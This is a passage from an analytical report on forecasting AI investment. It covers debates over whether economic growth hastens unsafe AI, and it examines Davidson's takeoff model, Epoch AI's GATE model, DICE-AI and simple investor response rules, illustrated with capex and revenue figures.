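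The time-shift arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long slower growth would have delayed unsafe AI. Suppose that unsafe AI needs the amount of compute that a world with 4 per cent growth reaches in 2035, 22 years after Yudkowsky wrote. If the AI share is constant and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a world with 1 per cent growth reaches that amount only two years later. If progress in chips slows in proportion to output growth, reaching it takes 87 years instead of 22. So the case for slower growth depends heavily on whether it slows progress in chips. Yudkowsky was much more confident that slower progress in chips was good news than that a weak economy was. When a commenter asked about a world where computing improved by only 4 or 5 per cent a year, he thought its chance of survival would be much higher.

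Another commenter, Wei Dai, supported Yudkowsky with an example. In his example, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit on the second. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow with output at 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. Safety researchers have done 100 units of work by then in either case, so slower growth alone doesn't help them finish first. It does give them 65 more years in which something else might change the odds, such as a movement that brings more people into safety research.

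The example also assumes that AI work keeps a constant share of output. If AI work instead grows by 77 per cent a year because its share is rising, unsafe AI arrives in 7.1 years. Adding 5 per cent output growth brings it forward by only five months.

Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, thought Yudkowsky had growth's effect on parallel work backwards. If output grows without more people, each person gets more done in a career. The number of researchers working in parallel stays the same, but each completes a larger part of the project before someone new has to take over and learn the subject. Growth would therefore help research that is hard to divide. Her argument is persuasive for tools that save researchers time, but weaker for the thinking itself, since doubling a country's income does not let anyone think twice as fast. It also applies only to output growth. A rise in the AI share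 brings in people from other work, as in the recent hiring by the leading developers, which makes research more parallel.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected mainly to the size of the effect. He listed five claims the argument needed, including that AI will arrive quite soon and that safety depends on a theory of stable goals, and gave less than a 1 per cent chance that all five were true. Even if they were, he guessed that a year with 1 per cent more productivity would make the future only 0.002 per cent worse, so the expected loss was 0.00002 per cent. He thought a lower risk of war alone would outweigh that loss by several orders of magnitude. Growth speeds up wars and accidents less than it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, so the world would go through fewer of them before reaching any given level of technology.

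Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if you split it into enough steps. He thought the argument needed only two claims, that growth adds resources to both kinds of AI work and that safety work is harder to divide. He was also asking about the direction of the effect, which can be clear even when the effect is tiny. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether one AI project could suddenly improve itself far beyond all others. Christiano thought this was unlikely, which meant that education, good government and peace could affect the outcome more.

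Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* presents a formal model in which faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe at first but improves humanity's chances of surviving in the long run. The model supports Christiano's side if the danger is spread over many years. It is less relevant to Yudkowsky's race, where the first powerful AI settles the outcome and there may be no later period of lower risk.

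The most important reply for forecasting came from a commenter, Kawoomba, who pointed out that research and development is such a small part of world output that almost any other effect can outweigh growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow their economies but speed up research on technology with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the general point. Whatever changes output may also change the share spent on AI, possibly by more.

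### How the share responds

Suppose that whenever output rises by 1 per cent, the share changes by *ε* per cent. AI spending then changes by about (1 + *ε*) per cent, and the time shift becomes:

(1 + *ε*) × ln(*f*) / *g*

If *ε* is zero, the earlier rule applies. If it is −1, growth has no effect on the date, and if it is below −1, faster growth delays AI. Christiano suggested in the 2013 discussion that *ε* is positive, because AI gets a larger share of extra income than of existing income.

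Current figures appear to support this more strongly than they do. US output is rising by about $1.5 trillion in 2026 and the four companies' capex by $315 billion. That is a fifth of the extra output, whereas capex was only 1.3 per cent of output in 2025. But most of that increase in capex would have come without any growth, because the companies are responding to what AI can do. Estimating *ε* requires a change in output unrelated to AI.

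In two recent slowdowns, output growth fell while the AI share rose, so a weaker economy does not automatically reduce the share. US growth fell to an annual rate of 0.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, when a government shutdown cut public spending, yet spending on technology kept expanding strongly, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). In 2026 the war with Iran raised energy prices, and the IMF expects world growth to fall from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent, but the four companies still planned to spend 77 per cent more than the year before. Neither slowdown was a recession in the companies' own markets, though.

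Such a recession would probably reduce the share as well as output, because it would hurt the companies' advertising and retail profits. Their operations generate $680 billion a year. If the recession cut that by 10 per cent and the companies reduced capex by the same $68 billion, capex would fall by about 9 per cent. With output down by 3 per cent, *ε* would be about 2. A company with good access to credit could borrow to cover the gap, and some might use the slump to hire researchers and buy land cheaply. Both responses would make *ε* smaller.

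A loss of confidence in AI could reduce both output and the share of it spent on AI. In an IMF scenario reported by Mint, disappointing results lead companies to cut AI investment sharply, American stocks could fall by 20 per cent, and world growth could end up 1.1 per cent below the main forecast by 2028. With the loss of output alone, AI spending would reach a given threshold about a week later. Most of the delay would come from the cut in investment, which also causes part of the fall in output.

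Higher interest rates have not stopped the boom so far. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero to above 5 per cent between March 2022 and July 2023, but capex by the largest spenders rose by more than half between 2022 and 2024. In October 2026 the IMF's director of research again described borrowing costs as high, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), but the four companies kept their spending plans almost unchanged.

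One reason AI spending has grown despite higher interest rates may be that interest is still a small part of the cost. Borrowing $600 billion at a rate one point higher costs $6 billion more a year, less than 1 per cent of current capex. Higher rates matter more to investors who expect profits far in the future, since one extra point lowers the present value of a profit ten years away by about 9 per cent. We can't tell from the past few years how AI spending would have grown at lower rates, because AI improved quickly over the same period. AI investment may also have pushed rates up by adding to inflation.

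The Manhattan Project and Apollo are evidence for Kawoomba's point about rivalry. The US government expanded each within a few years, far faster than economic growth could have raised spending. But the US economy also grew quickly during both, so they don't show that rivalry raises the share while slowing growth. Rivalry can also reduce compute even if governments spend far more, because much of the world's computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea, and a conflict could cut off those supplies.

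### Naming the cause

In the 2013 discussion, the commenter roystgnr noted that growth adds up almost everything people do, so it cannot change while all else stays equal. A forecaster therefore most needs to know why growth changed, which a statement such as "growth is one point higher" leaves out. The table works through four causes, with spending growing by 77 per cent a year. The 1.1 per cent figure comes from the IMF, and the table treats it as a fall in output. The other sizes are assumptions chosen to show the method.

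| Cause | Output | AI spending | Shift from output alone | Shift from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy becomes cheaper after the war | +2% | +2% | 13 days earlier | 13 days earlier |
| A recession cuts the four companies' cash flow | −3% | −9% | 19 days later | 2 months later |
| Investors lose confidence in AI | −1.1% | −30% | 7 days later | 7.5 months later |
| The US and China begin an arms race | −5% | +12% | 1 month later | 2 months earlier |

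In the last row, company spending falls with output, but the US government adds a project of $122 billion a year, the amount Berg and Ho treat as equivalent to the Manhattan Project, so AI spending rises although the economy shrinks. If the arms race also made chips 20 per cent more expensive, the larger budget would buy 7 per cent less compute than before, and a compute threshold would be reached about a month later.

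Published growth forecasts also depend on assumptions about what will affect growth. The IMF expects world growth of 3.4 per cent in 2027, but The Korea Times reports that the forecast assumes AI demand will moderate and oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. Combining that growth rate with an AI share that keeps rising by 69 per cent a year would be inconsistent with the assumption about AI demand.

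A well-stated scenario starts with the cause, then gives the size and duration of its effect on output, the country, and its separate effects on the AI share and chip prices. For example, a scenario might be that shipping through the Strait resumes in March 2027, cheaper energy leaves US output 2 per cent higher from 2028 onwards, and the AI share and chip prices stay on their previous paths. A spending threshold in the 2030s then comes 13 days earlier if the share is still rising, and about five months earlier if it has reached its ceiling. If the extra 2 per cent came from building more data centres instead, the forecaster would have to raise the share as well.

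## Modelling investors who react to visible results

The scenarios so far set the AI share by hand, so nothing AI does can change what investors spend. But real companies look at last year's results before they approve next year's data centres. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an early and detailed attempt to include this behaviour in a forecast. In its model, the share of world output spent on AI rises faster once AI can do enough of the economy's work.

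### One cycle of the model

Davidson measures AI's impact by the percentage of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could "readily automate". A task that hasn't been automated yet still counts if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority, and if there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it.

The model then repeats a short calculation for each period:

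1. The world spends part of its output on chips, which add to the existing stock.
2. The largest training run uses a fraction of that stock, which, together with the current algorithms, determines its effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, 20 per cent of cognitive tasks need a run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them need 10^36.
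4. Automated tasks raise output and speed up research on chips and algorithms.
5. Once AI can readily automate 6 per cent of tasks, investors "wake up" to its economic potential, and spending grows faster from then on.

The growth rates come from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, which describes them as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The table converts them to yearly multiples.

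| Spending on | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The largest training run | 2.1-fold until 2030, then in line with the world's computing | 2.6-fold, later 1.25-fold |
| Chip research | 1.04-fold | 1.19-fold |
| Algorithm research | 1.22-fold | 1.28-fold |

(The 2.1-fold figure follows from Davidson's expectation that the largest run would go from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030.)

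Spending on the largest run slows after its first surge because the run reaches a cap on its share of the world's computing, which Davidson puts at about 10 per cent of what the world's chips could do in a year. After that, the run can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. He based the 1.25-fold rate on wartime munitions production, the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC and the time it takes to build a chip factory. So once visible results persuade his investors, they will pay for as many chips as they can get, and how fast the share spent on AI grows will depend on how fast factories expand.

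Davidson gives inconsistent growth rates for the fraction of computing used in the largest run, so anyone reusing these numbers should check the rate. In the summary, Davidson writes that the fraction triples each year but gives a continuous growth rate of 72 per cent, which is only a doubling. The full report uses 110 per cent (a tripling) in one place and 75 per cent in its totals. The 2.6-fold figure in the table uses the lower rate.

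After wake-up, spending grows faster than it did earlier in the model, but not faster than it has historically. According to the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, spending on the largest training run grew about 3.2-fold a year over the previous decade and is expected to double each year while AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks.

Output plays a small part at first. World spending on chips grows at a continuous rate of 22 per cent after wake-up, of which 3 points come from ordinary growth in world output and 19 from a rising share. AI then raises output growth as it automates more tasks. In the simplest version of the model:

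extra output growth = 0.5 × fraction of cognitive tasks automated × growth of effective compute

The 0.5 is the share of world output that Davidson assumes pays for cognitive work. If effective compute grows at 100 per cent a year, automating 20 per cent of tasks adds 10 percentage points to output growth. AI-driven growth adds more to chip spending than human investment does only once this contribution passes 22 points, which happens when AI has automated about 45 per cent of tasks. Davidson notes that bottlenecks would delay this point.

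### How much the result depends on spending

Davidson and his collaborators at Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. Among runs that reached 100 per cent of cognitive tasks by 2100, the median time to get there from 20 per cent was 2.9 years. A tenth of those runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, probably from another version of the model. With Davidson's single best guess for every input, the model gives about five years, or 14 if AI does nothing to speed up research or raise output.

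Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time and listed the seven that affected this interval most. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap between that and the compute needed to automate 20 per cent of tasks. The list includes the returns to software research, but not the wake-up threshold, the growth of spending or its ceiling. One reason is that the interval starts at 20 per cent of tasks, usually some time after investors wake up.

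Ignoring what AI contributes, Davidson estimates that effective compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 powers of ten) while the largest training run's fraction of the world's computing is rising, and 2.5-fold a year (0.4 powers of ten) afterwards. The base case below uses a simplified version of the model, with a gap of four powers of ten and room for the fraction to rise tenfold.

| Change to the base case | Years from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks |
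| --- | --- |
| None | 7.5 |
| No room for the fraction to rise | 10 |
| Room for it to rise a hundredfold | 5.7 |
| World chip spending grows at a continuous 10% a year | 8.6 |
| World chip spending grows at a continuous 40% a year | 6.3 |
| Gap of one power of ten | 1.4 |
| Gap of eight powers of ten | 17.5 |

Davidson would be surprised by chip spending outside 10 to 40 per cent. Varying it across that whole range changes the result by little more than two years, compared with 16 years for his range for the gap.

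The model's ceiling on spending rarely matters, because AI usually automates all cognitive tasks before spending reaches it. Davidson lets the world spend up to 10 per cent of its output on computing and a tenth of that on one training run, so a run can cost at most 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion today. (One passage in the full report puts the limit on computing at 30 per cent, apparently left over from an earlier draft.) A much lower ceiling could change the result, though. The earlier section on how far the share can rise put the middle ceiling for the largest run at 0.14 per cent of US output, about a twenty-seventh of Davidson's. In the simplified model, losing that much compute would cause a delay of up to three and a half years at the slower pace.

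The share affects the arrival date more than the interval. Davidson compared his dates with those from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. He estimated that faster growth in the share of world output going to a training run brought full automation forward by about two years, and that AI's help with research and output brought it forward by about six.

### Criticisms of wake-up and of the model's GDP

The most basic objection to Davidson's model is that its investors make no decisions, so they never compare a data centre's cost with its likely profit. Davidson concedes that the model "makes hacky assumptions" about investment, and in a later discussion he called the missing profit incentives a significant weakness. He pointed to Epoch AI's work on a model in which investors maximise profits, which Epoch has since published as *GATE*. Adding profit motives creates its own difficulty, since Epoch AI's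 *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the optimal investment for 2025 in GATE was $25 trillion.

The amount of compute at which AI reaches the threshold also depends partly on how Davidson drew the curve from compute to tasks. He had estimates of the compute needed for 20 and 100 per cent of tasks and filled in the rest with a formula, in which going from about 1 to 20 per cent takes half as many powers of ten of compute as going from 20 to 100. His best guess was that it takes at least as many. He chose the shorter distance because the longer one would sometimes have implied that existing AI could already do far more work than its revenue suggested. So even a forecaster who accepts the 6 per cent threshold can't be confident about how much compute it takes before investors react.

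As a result, making partial automation easier brings full automation closer even if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, because investors react sooner and AI starts helping with research earlier. This looks strange but is reasonable if investors respond as Davidson assumes. Otherwise, part of the gain disappears.

Wake-up also happens only once in the model and is permanent. Davidson worried that the modelled response was too slow, since chip research might more than double in one jump before settling into steady growth. He didn't model investors who wake up, lose money and stop. For a forecast of the share, that omission matters more than the slow response, because the railway and telecoms booms both ended in a fall.

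The model's treatment of GDP has errors in both directions. It assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do a task, which Davidson says strongly suggests that its output growth is too fast. But it also leaves out a source of growth, because AI speeds up only research on chips and algorithms, while technology in the rest of the economy improves at a fixed rate. Davidson argues that this omission is small at first, because extra research takes years to raise output. He also expects only short delays in adopting AI in the areas most important to AI progress, such as AI research and chip production, because they face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. This defends his capability dates well, but it gives less support to his GDP figures, which depend on hospitals, law firms and builders changing how they work.

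### What happened between 2022 and 2026

In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the table of results published with the model, the median wake-up date is 2036. Investors wake up by mid-2026 in only a tenth of the runs, a prediction that can be tested against the spending record.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The table compares what followed with the capex of the largest data-centre owners. *Annualised revenue* is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a similar calculation.

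| Year | Capex | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $155 billion (five companies) | – | – |
| 2024 | $250 billion (four companies) | $6 billion | – |
| 2025 | $410 billion (four companies) | over $20 billion | – |
| 2026 | $725 billion planned (four companies) | over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion | over $65 billion |

The revenue figures differ in quality. OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the company's numbers for 2024 and 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, citing unnamed sources. Anthropic's figure for the end of July comes from a single unnamed source quoted by Reuters (August 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly given a growth rate instead. He said revenue and usage grew at an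 annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth (Clubic, May 2026).

Capex grew by at least 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, then by 64 per cent in 2025 and 77 per cent in 2026. The products were already available before this acceleration, but most of their revenue came later. When the four companies decided to spend $160 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion a year. It has since grown by a larger percentage than capex, though from a far smaller base.

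Yearly totals can't prove that ChatGPT caused the spending. The data-centre owners also had their own cloud customers, whose orders the table leaves out. But revenue at the leading AI developers was clearly too small in 2024 to have paid for the expansion, so investors must have been acting on expectations.

Davidson estimates that automating 1 per cent of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, so the 6 per cent threshold corresponds to $3 trillion. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was 0.2 per cent of that, which put AI far below the threshold even if customers got ten times as much value as they paid for. In 2026, the two developers' combined $105 billion to $135 billion corresponds to 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tasks at face value, or 2 to 3 per cent with the same tenfold allowance. Davidson counts what organisations could automate within a year, and AI might be able to do more than customers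 have so far asked of it, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough to put AI at the threshold in 2024.

Investors had even less to react to in national output. US growth in 2025 was ordinary, and AI's most visible contribution to it was the building of data centres. So investment rose steeply before the use of AI had any large effect on output.

The evidence fits Davidson's explanation better than his threshold. He expected investors to wake up by the time AI was producing trillions of dollars of value, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. The model's code can't represent a demonstration, so it triggers wake-up only when AI can automate 6 per cent of tasks. A forecaster using the model today should set wake-up no later than 2025.

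Spending on the largest training runs has accelerated much less than capex. Davidson cites an estimate of about $10 million for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and GPT-4.5 probably cost about $375 million in early 2025. That is growth of 3.6-fold a year, only a little faster than in the decade before, and GPT-5 then used less compute. Investors' change of mind shows up in how much capacity they built, while spending on the largest run had already been growing quickly for years.

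### Why GDP is a poor signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that world GDP is a poor guide to both the timing and the speed of AI progress. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this and faster GDP growth, but the two effects may need different capabilities and take different lengths of time to appear, so there is little reason to expect them together. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

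His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled ports along much of the African and Asian coasts. World output was still close to its old trend and didn't noticeably accelerate until around 1850, so someone watching only GDP would have missed one of the largest shifts of power.

Paul Christiano still expected GDP to accelerate first, partly because AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could profit from one generation of AI before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen and claims only that the link is loose. They therefore disagree mostly about how long businesses take to adopt new AI, which the example of the conquest of the Americas can't settle.

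The lag is the part of Kokotajlo's argument that is useful for forecasting investment, and it does not depend on his views about risk. The growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo forced costly reorganisation and could reduce output at first. Investors who waited for evidence in GDP that AI worked might see growth fall just as companies began to adopt it. *Takeoff speeds report* makes a similar point about lags, citing Kokotajlo.

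GDP is also a flawed signal for a response rule because data-centre construction raises it. A rule that increased AI investment whenever GDP grew would count investors' own spending as evidence that the spending had paid off.

### What investors can watch instead

Revenue is the most direct evidence that customers will pay for AI, but when growth is fast, annualised figures exaggerate how much money has come in. If OpenAI's annualised revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $70 billion nine months later, the company would have received about $30 billion in that time. Annualised revenue is the better measure of current demand, but what the company could have spent from its own sales depends on the amount it received.

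A shortage of chips can also cause low revenue. Demand from Anthropic's customers in early 2026 far exceeded what the company had planned for, and a developer in that position can sell only as much as its chips can serve. A forecaster who mistook a resulting slowdown in sales for weak demand would lower the share of output spent on AI when investors had good reason to raise it. Prices and waiting lists help to distinguish a chip shortage from weak demand.

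Benchmark scores usually rise before revenue does, because researchers can test a model before most customers have found a use for it. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress well once models become capable enough, as has happened with METR's time horizon for the strongest models. A higher score also doesn't show that anyone will pay for the improvement.

A company afraid of falling behind may react to its rivals' spending, which is public every quarter, before it has results of its own. Forecasts need to treat this carefully because each company's reaction can prompt further reactions from the others. Suppose every company raises its spending by 0.5 per cent whenever the others raise theirs by 1 per cent. Good news that would make each company spend 1 per cent more if it ignored its rivals then makes them all spend 2 per cent more, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the response is 0.9 per cent,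 the final increase is 10 per cent. Spending cuts after bad news are multiplied in the same way, so a boom that depends heavily on rivalry can shrink quickly.

### Writing a response rule

A simple rule makes next year's growth in the share depend on how this year's revenue compared with expectations:

growth of the share = *b* + *a* × (*R* − *E*) − *d*

*R* is the growth of AI revenue and *E* is the growth investors had expected, both as logarithms. *b* is how fast the share grows if revenue meets expectations, and *a* is how strongly investors respond to a surprise. *d* is zero in a normal year and positive after an accident that frightens investors, customers or regulators. The forecaster then multiplies the new share by output and applies the ceiling. Davidson's rule is a special case in which *a* and *d* are always zero and *b* jumps once, at 6 per cent of tasks.

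The table applies the rule to the four companies' capex, starting from $725 billion in 2026. *b* is equivalent to 30 per cent a year, as in the middle case for the ceiling. Output grows by 5 per cent and investors expect revenue to double. The values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 for *d* after an accident are assumptions. The last column shows how much earlier or later spending reaches a given threshold if the change is never offset later and the share is still below its ceiling.

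| What happens | Share of US output in 2027 | Capex in 2027 | Shift in date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue doubles, as expected | 2.9% | $990 billion | – |
| Revenue triples | 3.6% | $1,210 billion | 8 months earlier |
| Revenue grows by 20% | 2.3% | $770 billion | 10 months later |
| Revenue falls by 20% | 1.8% | $630 billion | 18 months later |
| Revenue doubles, but there is a serious accident | 2.2% | $730 billion | 12 months later |

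In this model, revenue growth of 20 per cent, though high for most industries, stops the share of output spent on AI from rising because investors had expected revenue to double. A recession that cut output by 3 per cent but left AI revenue on track would delay spending by only about a month.

The record since 2022 is not enough to estimate *a* well. Revenue and capex both rose in every year for which there are figures, so there is no example of investors responding to a bad year. They may react more strongly to disappointment than to success, particularly as the companies borrow more and lenders begin to worry about repayment. A model could allow for this by setting *a* to 0.5 for good surprises and 1 for bad ones. Revenue growth of 20 per cent would then reduce the share to 1.7 per cent of output instead of leaving it almost unchanged.

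There is slightly more evidence about accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses in training that followed hardly changed the four companies' capex guidance for 2026. That suggests a *d* close to zero for an accident of that size, at least in the first few months. But the companies had already ordered much of the year's equipment, so their 2027 budgets will be a better test. A *d* of 0.3 would suit a worse accident, such as one that led governments to stop the sale of the most capable models.

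Spending also responds to revenue with a delay. A company that has signed contracts for chips and buildings can't cut spending as soon as revenue disappoints, and one that wants to expand may wait a year or two for a new data centre. The forecaster can spread the response over two years, with perhaps a third of it in the first. In the case where revenue falls by 20 per cent, the share would then still rise slightly in 2027, to about 2.5 per cent, and most of the cut would come in 2028.

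A forecaster has to write down *E* before the results arrive. Otherwise, they can explain any change in spending afterwards by deciding that investors had expected more, or less, than they got.

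## Modelling investors who look ahead

A rule that makes spending follow results cannot explain the jump in capex in 2025, which came before most of the revenue. Economists model investors who look ahead by assuming what those investors expect AI to be able to do, then working out how much they would choose to spend. A forecaster can also work backwards, estimating what investors expect from how much they spend or the interest rates they accept.

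### The three modules of GATE

Epoch AI released its GATE model in March 2025. In the model, a single imagined decision-maker, the *social planner*, runs the world economy and knows in advance how AI will develop.

The first module converts money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, pay for research that makes chips cheaper, or pay for better algorithms. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. About 30 per cent of the compute stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, so ideas get harder to find.

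The second module turns effective compute into automated tasks. At the start, AI can do 10 per cent of the economy's tasks. With the default settings in *GATE*, this share stays there until AI's capability matches a training run of about 10^30.6 operations. It then rises by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in effective compute and reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5. Both thresholds are for 2025 algorithms, so the requirement for full automation is stricter than Davidson's 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms.

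In the third module, AI systems work alongside people as "digital workers". Their combined labour and ordinary capital, such as factories and roads, produce the world's output. Tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Technology outside AI does not improve. The planner then divides the output between consumption and investment, and the cycle repeats.

### The planner's problem

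The planner chooses how much to consume and invest at every point in time so as to

maximise ∫ *e*^(−(*β* − *n*)*t*) × *u*(*c*) d*t*

subject to *C* + *I*_K + *I*_AI ≤ *Y*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *C* is total consumption, *I*_K is ordinary investment, and *I*_AI is spending on chips and the two kinds of research. Population grows at rate *n*. The planner's impatience, *β*, is 5 per cent a year by default. The function *u* converts consumption into satisfaction:

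*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*)

The parameter *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar 37 per cent as highly. The planner keeps moving money into AI until one more dollar there would bring no more discounted satisfaction than a dollar of consumption today.

Under these rules the AI share rises before AI produces much. The largest training run in the model starts at 5 × 10^25 operations, about 70,000 times too small to automate any new task. Running AI systems for longer can make up for a factor of about 300, but training still has to grow about 230-fold before AI can automate the first new task. The planner pays for this growth because full automation will be worth so much later. Waiting would also cost more, since the price of compute rises steeply when the planner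 adds a lot of it at once. Because the planner already knows what is coming, the model doesn't need the wake-up threshold that triggers faster spending in Davidson's model.

### What the planner spends

With the default settings, the planner invests 24 per cent of world output in AI in the first year. Epoch AI gives this investment as $25 trillion for 2025. The release announcement for *GATE* put the initial share at 20 per cent and concluded more generally that investment in compute may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $410 billion on capex in 2025, about one-sixtieth of $25 trillion.

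In the model, world output grows by 6 to 60 per cent a year while AI takes over tasks, which is 2 to 20 times its usual rate of 3 per cent. The default run has growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch's researchers consider extremely unlikely. They recommend the model for its general patterns and warn against treating its numbers as forecasts. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes Ege Erdil, one of the model's authors, as saying that he does not predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years. Erdil said that some reasonable settings do give this result, but he expects such growth later and is unsure of the model.

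Nearly all of the rise in the AI share happens at the start. The planner immediately raises AI spending from about 0.2 to 24 per cent of output, a 120-fold increase. Even if the planner then spent all output on AI, the share could rise only another fourfold. So after the first year, AI spending can keep growing for long only if output does.

### Why companies invest far less

The expense of rapid expansion can't fully explain the gap, because GATE already includes steep *adjustment costs*, the extra cost of building quickly. At the default values, spending $200 billion a year on chips adds compute at a rate of 1.3 times the existing stock per year. Spending $25 trillion, 125 times as much, raises that rate to only 5.4, about four times as much compute, yet the planner still chooses to spend the money. Adjustment costs explain the gap only if the real ones are steeper than GATE's, or if beyond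 some point no amount of money can buy more chips that year. The second possibility is realistic, because a new chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

Companies also don't know how far automation will go. An optional add-on to the model represents this by giving the planner several possible curves from compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some stop rising before AI can do everything. The planner assigns each curve a probability and discards it once events contradict it. Epoch tested a planner who thinks automation is equally likely to stop at 30 per cent of tasks or reach 100 per cent. This planner can't tell which is right until AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, so it has to spend a lot on compute before finding out.

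A second add-on covers *R&D externalities*, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. A company that finds a better algorithm can't stop its rivals from learning from it, so it has less reason to look for one. In Epoch's test, the planner counts only a tenth of its research spending when predicting what the research will achieve, and it never corrects the resulting underestimate.

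The externalities add-on alone barely changes investment in 2025, probably because it doesn't change the return on buying chips. Adding uncertainty as well reduces investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still some 40 times what the four companies spent. The true curve in GATE always reaches full automation, so the uncertainty add-on can model investors who are too cautious, but not what happens if the pessimists are right and investors have built data centres for demand that never comes.

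Neither add-on deals with the gains that customers keep, which the planner counts but a company does not because it cannot charge for them. Suppose full automation arrives in 20 years and is then worth $50 trillion a year, Epoch's rough figure for what the world pays its workers. With the default preferences and consumption per person growing by 3 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future at about 9 per cent a year and values this at $90 trillion today. An investor who requires a return of 15 per cent would value it at $20 trillion. If that investor expected to keep only a tenth of the gains, the value would fall to $2 trillion, not much more than the four companies' $1.4 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2026. Investors may also expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, which would lower the value further.

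The model may also be wrong about AI. It assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and that software can replace workers even in jobs that would need robots. It leaves out the data that training needs and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Epoch AI concedes that investors may be able to see errors of this kind, but still treats the results as some evidence that, leaving aside the harm AI might do, the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak because the $25 trillion depends on the same rapid automation that produces 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Epoch doesn't believe.

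### A planner with less to gain

A planner who looks ahead does not always invest a huge amount at once. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. Its planner also maximises discounted satisfaction, but AI only raises productivity growth and gradually takes over more tasks. The paper models two cases, one where AI has an effect like that of earlier information and communications technology and one where its effect is like that of the Industrial Revolution.

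| | AI like earlier ICT | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in output per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Best AI investment rate in 2100 with little climate policy | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Best AI investment rate in 2100 if warming stays below 2°C | 3.7% | 12.7% |

In the ICT-like case without climate damage, the best investment rate falls and then rises, reaching about 2.1 per cent of output in 2050 and 3.7 per cent in 2100. Ye and colleagues attribute this to faster productivity growth combined with the build-up of capital. (The paper also gives 3.64 per cent for 2050 under climate policies, but that figure is probably for 2100.) A forecaster who assumes that the AI share rises steadily to its ceiling would miss such a dip. While the share was falling, any growth in AI spending would have to come from growth in output.

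The planners in the two models both look ahead, but they differ mainly in what they expect. In GATE, AI will one day do all work, and it is worth spending a quarter of world output to bring that day closer. In the second model, DICE-AI, growth reaches about 4 per cent at most, so the planner has much less reason to hurry. A forecast that assumes investors look ahead therefore also has to state how large a change they expect and when.

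In DICE-AI, output and the AI share can also fall together. Climate damage makes the economy poorer and reduces the future return on AI capital. With little climate policy, these effects lower the best investment rate in the ICT-like case by 0.47 percentage points, or about an eighth, in 2100. Policies that limit warming reverse most of the fall, although they also cost money that could have gone to AI.

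### Inferring expectations from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI must be to justify what companies spend. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. In their model, a *boom* is a sudden rise in the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity becomes *B* times as high, companies want *B* times as much capital.

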